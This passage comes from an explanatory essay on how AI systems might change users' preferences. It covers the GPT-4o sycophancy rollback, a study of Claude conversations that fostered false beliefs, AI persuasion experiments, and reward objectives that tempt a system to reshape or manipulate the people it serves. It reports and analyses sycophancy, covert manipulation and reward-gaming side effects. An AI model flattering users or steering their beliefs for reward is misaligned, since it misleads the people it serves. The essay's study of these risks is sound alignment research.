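A problem similar to the one in the therapy setting appeared in a real product a few months later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a trial group of users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

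This is the best-known case of user ratings pushing a deployed assistant in a harmful direction. But the diagnosis is OpenAI's own, made after the event, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the cause. Its account also covers only what users rewarded and how the model behaved, and includes no measurement of whether anyone's beliefs or preferences changed in those few days.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or having acted against their values. The conversations took place on Claude's website between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations. Severe potential for false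 beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations. Typically, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did so emphatically, and the user built on the answer.

The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

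The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, the closest of the three to changed preferences. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier relied on signs such as regret expressed in the same conversation. Someone whose values an assistant had completely changed would have nothing to regret, just as Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, so the method could detect only changes that people later rejected. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as likely lower bounds.

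The figures are rough in other ways too. More than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so being one level off can turn "moderate" into "severe". There was also no comparison group, and someone who believed his colleagues were spying on him might have gone on believing it without Claude.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a smaller share, as one would expect, since these users were expressing regret. A developer who trained directly on these ratings would therefore discourage harm only when users noticed it, and would otherwise reward it.

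Developers don't have to train on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers, they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies from Claude. Picking from more replies didn't make harmful ones much more or less common, so the preference model neither reproduced nor corrected for the users' apparent preference for them.

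### Experiments with social media feeds

To find out whether an algorithm changes people, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports such a comparison, made with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a random selection of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform and lasted three months.

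People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, including more political content. But the researchers found no significant change in users' polarisation on issues, feelings about the other party, or knowledge of politics. This counts against the idea that ranking for engagement quickly changes people's politics. It doesn't rule out slower effects, since most of these users had already spent years with the algorithm, and three months without it may not undo its effects.

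Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that reordering people's feeds changed how they felt about the other political party. Without the platform's help, they reordered the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers showed some people more of these posts and others fewer. People who saw fewer felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

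The two results are compatible. Guess and colleagues replaced a whole ranking system, which changed many things about the feed at once, and some of those changes may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post that they had reason to think would have a strong effect. Their experiment shows that ranking can change how people feel, which is closer to a preference than anything else measured on real people so far. But the researchers chose the direction of the change, so the experiment doesn't show that an algorithm maximising engagement would make a change in the same direction.

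### AI systems told to persuade

The strongest evidence that AI can change people's views comes from experiments in which researchers instructed it to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

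| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| The top tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen and researched the issues in advance, and they could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of debaters.

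The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found facts and evidence to be the main source of AI's persuasive power. It reports conflicting results on personalisation. One study found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. Even if personalisation adds little, the targeting that Williams and colleagues saw could still be a concern, because a model that picks out the most susceptible people doesn't need to tailor its arguments very well.

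If people were persuaded by information, much of what changed may be their beliefs. Someone who learns that a policy would cut waiting times can come to support it while still wanting the same thing as before, good health care. A 0 to 100 rating of the policy can't distinguish this from a change in her values. The ratings were also collected right after the conversation, so they aren't enough on their own to establish that the change lasted.

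In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. AI can therefore change what people do, not just what they tell researchers. But this doesn't show that the AI changed what people wanted, because donors may have already cared about children and needed only a reason to act.

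In all of these conversations, the AI argued for a position because researchers had asked it to. The conversations show that current systems have the ability that the DR-MDP examples assume, but not that training would lead a system to use it unasked. To test this directly, researchers would have to train an assistant on real people's satisfaction over months, without instructing it to persuade, and compare its users with a control group on questions about what they want from their lives. Williams and colleagues considered repeated training on real users but decided that it would be very costly and might be unethical, so they simulated the users instead.

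## Which preferences should count when a person changes?

Carroll and colleagues begin their paper on the DR-MDP with a case in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. She then tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. The assistant must either override her current request or ignore an instruction she gave for exactly this situation.

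If Alice is on a diet and asks her assistant for a burger, the assistant can't tell from the request alone whether she has changed her mind about the diet. She may just be hungry and still want to eat well, in which case she will regret the burger tomorrow. Or she may have thought it over and decided that the diet was making her miserable.

Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains two examples that support opposite answers. In one, a boy wants to be a poet when he grows up, even if he no longer wants it then. He loses the wish as an adult, and few people think he now has a reason to write poems for the boy's sake. In the other, a young Russian socialist who will inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her. In middle age he does ask, and Parfit thinks she could reasonably feel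 that she is still bound to the young man. Alice is more like the Russian, because she foresaw that she might change and asked for protection against it.

An AI assistant could keep such a promise more reliably than a spouse, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this is true only if Alice can't switch it off, and the researchers who devised assistance games wanted her to be able to switch it off.

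### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give an assistant. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates what happens.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Appeal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | She is the one living through that moment | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
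| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can shape the person who will judge it |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing her | It can lock her preferences in, or make her miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the system | She can develop, and the system gets no credit for steering her | The system can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
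| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at each step, if the system leaves her development unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | It often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, one step at a time | The system can't plan to profit later from changing her | Influence that works at once still pays, and the system is less capable |
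| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer selects | It works if the designer selects well | Nobody has an agreed way to select, and the system may still lead her away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could come about | No version is worse off than without the system | It may permit only inaction |

The conspiracy example shows several of these failures. Doing nothing scores 10 by Bob's original preferences and −100 by his altered ones. Showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his altered ones.

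Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. Under real-time reward, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only if there are at least three steps, but under final reward one step is enough. Afterwards, Bob scores that step at 100 if the system has shown him a conspiracy theory, and at only 10 if it has left him alone. Final reward also has a perverse solution for the man who longs to be a poet but will hate the life. The highest-scoring plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that his old ambition returns and, looking back, he approves of a career he hated.

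RLHF resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step. Raters judge a reply after reading all of it, when it may already have flattered them, sounded authoritative or hidden something from them. If a whole reply counts as one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues make these comparisons informally, and each depends on simplifying assumptions about who gives the feedback and when.

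Natural shifts reward evaluates each step by the preferences that the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

$$U_{NS} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing. If Alice had a 30% chance of abandoning her diet by March without any help, the preferences she would have after abandoning it would get 30% of the weight for March, and those she would have if she kept to it would get the other 70%. This avoids locking Bob in. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him one more conspiracy theory and then stops, because he would have recovered on his own by the second step. But the would-be poet would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still talks him into the life he will hate.

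Constrained real-time reward handles the poet's case by permitting only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the assistant. This is severe because a cognitive state in a DR-MDP includes beliefs as well as tastes, so the restriction, taken literally, stops an assistant from telling Alice anything about nutrition that she wouldn't have found out anyway. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy it allows is to do nothing.

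A system that maximizes myopic reward leaves the original Bob unchanged, because showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 now and later rewards don't count. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way, because showing him another conspiracy theory scores 100 now.

Privileged reward would solve the problem if designers knew which version of a person to trust. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. These ideal conditions are out of reach and also open to dispute. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives rather than in calm reflection.

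Carroll and colleagues suspect that much existing training comes closest to an accidental version of privileged reward. Developers merge feedback from many people in many states of mind, and the resulting reward function may not belong to any state a real person could be in.

### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, starts from the idea that an assistant should never leave any version of a person worse off than if it didn't exist. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

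$$\mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathbb{E}U_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Each side is an expected total reward, with every step scored by the reward function for θ. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. The rule never compares the size of one self's gain with that of another's loss, so it doesn't require 100 points to mean the same to both Bobs.

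ParetoUD does permit some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor either way. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to push Taylor into either career and doesn't favor either one. Ruth Chang would presumably object to a machine making this choice for Taylor.

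In Bob's case it permits nothing at all. Suppose that over *H* steps the system shows him *k* conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, this is worth

$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

Doing nothing is worth 10*H* to the original Bob, so a single conspiracy theory makes him worse off and the policy fails. The altered Bob would gain 200 points from each conspiracy theory, but no gain of his can outweigh the original Bob's veto. The altered Bob also can't veto inaction, even though he loses 100 points a step under it, because inaction is the standard that other policies have to meet.

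This protects Bob, but it would also protect an addiction. If a smoker's craving self rates every form of help as worse than no help, ParetoUD allows none, however much the smoker's other selves want it.

### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues give a second, sharper example of this problem. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. While she is tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

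Diana's scores match Bob's, with her tired self in place of his original one and her energised self in place of his altered one, and her preferences change in the same way. Any objective that depends only on these numbers must therefore treat nudging Diana exactly as it treats converting Bob. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone can't get both answers from one such objective. An objective that made the trainer leave Diana alone too, because she has said she doesn't want to be bothered, would forbid much of what people pay personal trainers to do.

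A defender of the mathematics could reply that the model is missing information, and that a fuller description would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant and express it as rewards, particularly for a system that must handle every kind of situation.

They conclude that all eight objectives "either err towards causing undesirable AI influence, or are overly risk-averse". They say this suggests that a straightforward solution may not exist, but they haven't proved that none does. They tested the objectives on a handful of small examples and used their own judgment to label the results desirable or undesirable, and they invite readers to dispute those labels. They also considered minimising the greatest regret that any of a person's selves could have, but expected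 this to fail because it compares regret across selves.

They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of how to do it. A designer can favour inaction and add value only where all of a person's selves agree, or can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. Diana's trainer is useful only if the designer chooses the second option.

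### What makes a change legitimate?

Bob and Diana change in different ways, but the reward numbers don't record the difference. Nora Ammann, who named the value change problem in 2023, argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, so an AI system can go wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. Designers who worry only about manipulation tend to overlook the second danger, which arises when a system optimizes initial reward.

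Tutoring is a useful test case because changing people is part of a tutor's job. Suppose an AI tutor teaches piano to Mia, who likes only pop songs, and after a year she prefers Bach. Most people would want to know more before deciding whether the tutor had done something wrong. A tutor who taught her only pop songs, to keep her tastes from changing, might also have failed her.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger (2023), finds that definitions of manipulation draw on four ideas:

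- Incentive: the tutor's training rewards it for changing Mia's taste, perhaps because pupils who like Bach take lessons for longer.
- Intent: the tutor behaves as though it chose its actions for that effect. For example, it stops praising Bach once she is converted.
- Covertness: Mia doesn't know that the tutor is doing this, or how.
- Harm: she ends up worse off.

The paper counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let researchers apply the definition without settling whether a machine can intend anything. The definition doesn't depend on harm, so a tutor that secretly trains Mia to stop liking pop music is manipulative even if she benefits. If the tutor announced its plan, it would not be manipulative, even if the change left her worse off.

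This seems right as an account of manipulation, but it doesn't settle which changes are legitimate. A tutor could tell Mia openly that it will nag her every evening until she gives in. Covertness is also hard to judge when a system has learned its methods from millions of conversations and its developers can't say why those methods work.

Franklin and colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, instead consider what the person wants for her own preferences. They describe two kinds of preference that ordinary reward learning leaves out. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, such as Mia's wish to enjoy classical music. A preference-change preference is about how her preferences form, such as her wish to make up her own mind by listening. If the tutor makes pop songs less appealing by playing them slightly out of tune, it may satisfy her meta-preference, but it violates her preference-change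 preference. She also couldn't correctly explain why she now prefers Bach, and according to one account they cite, that is what makes subliminal influence wrong.

Their view of how preferences form suggests that the tutor can't avoid influencing Mia. People often come to like things because they have been doing them, and on average they prefer activities they find easy. A year of practising Bach makes Bach easier, so her taste may change as a side effect of competent teaching.

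The recommendations that Franklin and colleagues collect from behavioural science sometimes conflict in such cases. One is to engage people's capacity for reflective choice, which a tutor can do by explaining what to listen for in a fugue. Another is to help people towards their existing goals without changing their ultimate ones. If Mia took up the piano only to play pop songs at parties, the tutor could follow the first recommendation and still break the second.

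Preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, can also change. The tutor might alter Mia's view of which tastes a serious person ought to have, and she would then approve of whatever it had done to her other preferences. If she is twelve and her parents signed her up, she may have no such view to begin with. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so somebody still has to weigh them.

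The approach does offer some help in Alice's case, because her original request was a preference about her own future preferences. The assistant has a reason to hold her to that request if she still wishes she didn't want fast food, and a much weaker one if she has dropped that wish too. A DR-MDP doesn't easily capture this difference because its reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this ability.

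### Asking the person before and after

A simpler test is to ask people whether the change was good for them. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Mia's tutoring passes this test if Mia is glad of her lessons, but converting Bob also passes, because the altered Bob is glad of the change.

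The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised this objection in 2022 and proposed that people should agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is good. This requirement excludes Bob's conversion. Unambiguous desirability extends the same idea to long sequences of actions. Pettigrew's version is more flexible in that it asks only for a person's overall judgment, which gives weight to what she values at other times as well as what she values at the moment. Diana can therefore dislike the nudge when she is tired and still agree that it is good for her overall.

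Mia may be unable to answer the earlier question. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences change what people care about and can't be imagined properly in advance. Her best-known example is having a child. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't simply picture both lives and choose the one she prefers, because she doesn't know what one of them would be like for her, and her preferences may change once she is living it. Learning to love Bach is a much smaller change but raises the same difficulty. A tutor that needs Mia's informed approval of her future taste before teaching her may never be able to begin.

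Pettigrew had already proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should decide in such cases by taking a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose Bob gives his original self weight *w* and his altered self weight 1 − *w*. Each step of doing nothing is then worth 10*w* − 100(1 − *w*), and each step of conspiracy theories is worth −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*). Doing nothing is better if *w* is above 20/31, or about 65%.

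This gives a definite answer without requiring every self to agree, but the answer depends on numbers that are hard to justify. If the altered Bob's scores were ten times as large, the original Bob would need a weight of about 95% to stop the conversion. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward but see two further problems. First, if a person resets the weights at each decision, their plans may become inconsistent. For example, if each Bob gives himself 80% of the weight, the original Bob might refuse conspiracy theories, but if a friend converts him, the altered Bob might ask for more. Second, the scores may already include how much Bob dislikes the prospect of being a happy conspiracy theorist, in which case the weights count that dislike twice.

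### Making the formation of preferences the target

Some recent work treats how people form preferences as part of the alignment problem. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) calls for researchers to treat values as changing over the long term rather than as static. Spizzirri argues that any fixed description of values will stop fitting, because AI systems change the situations in which people apply it. For instance, when machines write much of what people read, whether a human wrote something becomes a question of honesty in a way it wasn't before. He thinks retraining on new preference data doesn't help, because people express the new preferences in the old concepts. This last claim is doubtful, since people adjust their concepts as their circumstances change and later feedback can reflect that, although it may come too late to prevent some of the harm.

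*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal. It describes four layers of preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It says the system should try to improve a person's true well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within five limits on how it changes her.

| Limit | What it requires | For Mia's tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of her preferences don't conflict too much | Her lessons don't set her love of Bach against her wish to play with her friends |
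| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she doesn't regret how things went | She is glad that she took the lessons |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast, compared with a baseline | Her taste changes no faster than it would with a human teacher |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow | The tutor doesn't tell her that pop musicians can't read music |
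| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | She can still go back to pop, or give up the piano for the drums |

The limits are meant to work together, and they need to. An assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health would satisfy inner coherence, because her values would stop conflicting with her appetite. It would also satisfy reflective endorsement, which, like final reward, depends only on Alice's judgment at the end. Epistemic integrity would stop it from telling her that burgers are healthy, but not from changing the subject whenever she worried. Bounded influence would then have to provide most of the protection.

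Kanwal and Tran measure influence as the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy, and they limit both the total over time and the change at any one step. This measure can miss influence because it compares averages. A system that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right could leave the average unchanged and register no influence. Measuring the distance for each possible course of events and then averaging would fix this.

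The baseline matters more. If the alternative to the tutor is no lessons, almost everything Mia learns to like counts as influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. This is sensible, but it assumes that the way human tutors influence their pupils is acceptable. They leave open how to measure distance and how much influence to allow, and say both choices involve values as well as facts.

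They criticise ParetoUD because it is likely to recommend inaction in most real situations. They say this is because inaction leaves the person's reward function unchanged, but that isn't quite right, since Bob recovers when the system does nothing. Inaction always passes because ParetoUD compares every policy with inaction. They acknowledge a related weakness in their own proposal. Its baseline of not intervening helps to limit manipulation, but it is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

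Philosophers and economists discuss many such cases as adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen observed that people who live with lasting deprivation often scale down their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their lives are going. Suppose Mia has no interest in composing, because every composer she has heard of was a man and she has stopped thinking of it as something she might do. A tutor that follows her present preferences, or the preferences she would have developed without it, will never raise the subject. The test of asking her before and after also rules out introducing her to composing if she says beforehand that she would rather not try.

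In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum responds to adaptive preferences by listing capabilities that everyone should have, whether or not they currently want them, while leaving people free not to use them. On this view, the tutor should show Mia that she could compose, teach her enough to try, and accept her answer if she then says no. This treats her better than ignoring the possibility or pressing her until she likes it. But the reason for raising the subject doesn't come from Mia's earlier or later preferences, and someone other than Mia has to decide what goes on the list.

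## How is a reward function like an incomplete contract?

Like Nussbaum, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield looked beyond the individual's preferences for guidance, but for a more practical reason. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), they argue that nobody can write a reward function that covers everything people care about, and that AI researchers should study how people manage to work together under contracts that are also incomplete. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was the lead author of the first paper on assistance games, and Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics.

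### Why contracts have gaps

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every possible action in every possible situation. Real contracts rarely, if ever, do this. If a contract specifies only that a buyer will pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, it leaves out that the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas and that the seller doesn't mean to promise delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

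| | Contract | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The employer or buyer | The designer or user |
| Agent | The employee or seller | The AI system |
| Omitted term | A duty or exception that the contract doesn't mention | Something people value that the reward doesn't score |
| Nobody thought of it | The hurricane | A side effect that the designer didn't foresee |
| It costs too much to include | Lawyers' time | Engineers' time |
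| Nobody can make it work | A court couldn't check whether it had happened | No known method can teach it to the system |
| People leave it for later | They plan to renegotiate or let a court decide | They plan to revise the reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also draw on economics to warn against filling only the gaps that are easy to fill. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designers of a driverless car may need to reward speed less strongly than they could, because they have only crude ways to reward courtesy to other drivers.

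### What an omission can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how much damage a reward function can do when it omits something people care about. In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four quantities. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

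Suppose the site starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system helps at first because the site had too little revenue and engagement. But it keeps taking attention away from diversity and well-being after this stops being worthwhile, because losing them doesn't reduce its reward.

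The loss is small here because diversity and well-being stop falling at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a fixed reward omits something the person values, and that thing can fall far enough, a robot that keeps increasing its reward will eventually push overall value below any given level, however low. The theorem also requires, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. This is true, for example, when each further gain in one thing adds less value for the resources it uses.

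Uncertainty about θ doesn't help if every candidate θ omits the same thing. In the office-supplies game, every possible θ weighs paperclips against staples but gives no weight to the carpet, so the robot would ruin the carpet to make more of either.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. In the first, the robot must keep everything the reward omits exactly as it was. In the example this makes the system useless, because it can't increase its reward without taking attention from diversity or well-being. In the second, the designers keep revising the reward as the situation changes, which helps if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

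Combining the remedies leads to the best outcome. At each stage, the designers reward only the two things for which a little more attention would add the most and the least value, and the robot leaves everything else alone. In the example, it could trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then well-being for engagement quality until both were 5. But the designers would then have to reward diversity and well-being, which they left out because both are hard to measure.

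The theorem also assumes that the person has a complete utility function and that the robot's reward covers only part of it. It supports the claim that omissions from the reward are dangerous, but it doesn't show that community norms are the right way to fill the gaps.

### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue for norms using an example from an earlier paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, earning one point for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. Suppose the robot can carry 60 boxes an hour if it knocks the vase over and 50 if it goes round. Knocking the vase over earns more points, so the robot does that.

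An employer could hire a person on the same terms, at $1 a box, with a contract that doesn't mention vases. The worker would go around the vase. If she expects to pay $40 for it, breaking it leaves her with $20 instead of $50. She might also lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations, which come from law and custom, implied terms. They also protect the worker, who needn't finish the job if her employer locks her out.

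Giving the robot a rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody will care about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery, they may care about it a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it is as impossible to write all of a community's norms into a machine as it is to write a complete contract. They want the machine to predict how the community would judge an action in the circumstances, and to count predicted disapproval as a cost. They don't give a formula, but a simple version would be:

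$$\text{score}(a) = R(a) - \lambda \Pr(\text{the community would judge } a \text{ wrongful})$$

Here *R* is the designer's reward and λ is the penalty for wrongdoing. If λ is 40, the robot goes round the vase whenever it estimates the chance of condemnation to be above 25%. In the medical emergency that chance is close to zero, so the robot goes straight ahead.

In an assistance game, the robot would instead try to infer from the principal's behaviour whether she cares about the vase. If she has never dealt with anything like it, the robot has only its prior. Norms could improve that prior and supply some, but not all, of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine needs. To learn norms by watching people punish each other, a robot must already assume that people dislike criticism and exclusion.

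### Rules that matter and rules that don't

A robot that learns norms also has to work out which are important. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit. It calls a rule silly if following it has no such effect, as with a dress code, though people may care about it deeply.

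They illustrate this with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and smoke every part of the arrow. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A robot that learned arrow-making by inferring its purpose might leave out the dark feathers and the smoking, which would break Awá norms. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

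Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to explain why groups might have silly rules. In their model, people follow a group's rules only when a bystander would punish a violation. In interactions that involve an important rule, the person at risk gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers. Silly rules let them learn about it when nothing else is at stake, but punishers lose a small amount each time they signal that they would punish.

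The researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 people for each combination of settings. When members were already confident that 60% were punishers, silly rules only reduced their payoffs. The researchers then made members less confident but kept the true share at 60%. After meeting one bystander who doesn't punish, a confident member lowers her estimate only to about 59%, but an unsure member lowers hers to 40% and may leave for good. Silly rules now helped by giving members more evidence, provided that signalling reduced payoffs only slightly. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, the groups that survived had lost most of their members. When the true share fell to 40%, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

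Silly rules could be useful in this way, but that isn't evidence that the Awá keep theirs for this reason. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by reinforcement. For AI design, the distinction between silly and important rules matters most when a robot can't follow every rule and should give up the silly ones first. But if many machines ignored silly rules, people might find it harder to tell whether others would still enforce the important ones.

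### Are norms evidence or a target?

Suppose the vase belongs to a neighbour and the principal doesn't care about it. If norms are only evidence about her preferences, the robot should ignore them once it knows she doesn't care, and break the vase to save time. But if the robot should follow norms for their own sake, it should still go round the vase.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mostly treat norms as a target. They describe learning norms as a research programme separate from learning preferences, because norms emerge from many people interacting. They add that a person's preferences about actions that norms govern may result from predicting how others will react, and so are "not a primitive of choice". If Ann goes round vases only because she expects criticism for knocking them over, a robot that recorded this as her preference would also go round them in the medical emergency, when nobody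 would criticise her. Tan and colleagues later proposed a similar target, the standards of an assistant's social role.

However, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also define misalignment as a departure from the welfare of all the relevant humans, which would include the neighbour. A defender of assistance games could accept this, count the neighbour's reward too, and use norms as evidence about what everybody affected wants. This gives the right answer about the vase, but it differs from following the norm itself when a community enforces a norm that harms people. If Mia's neighbours disapproved of women who compose, a tutor that aimed to avoid disapproval would never mention composing to her, but one that used norms as evidence could treat this norm as bad evidence about what is good for her.

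The formula above also lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty for breaking a norm. If each box were worth 5 points, going straight ahead would be worth 300 − 40 = 260 and going round 250, so the robot would break the vase even if it were certain that everyone would condemn it. People treat some norms this way, such as parking rules, but they expect other norms to hold however much someone would gain by breaking them.

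### A machine doesn't fear punishment

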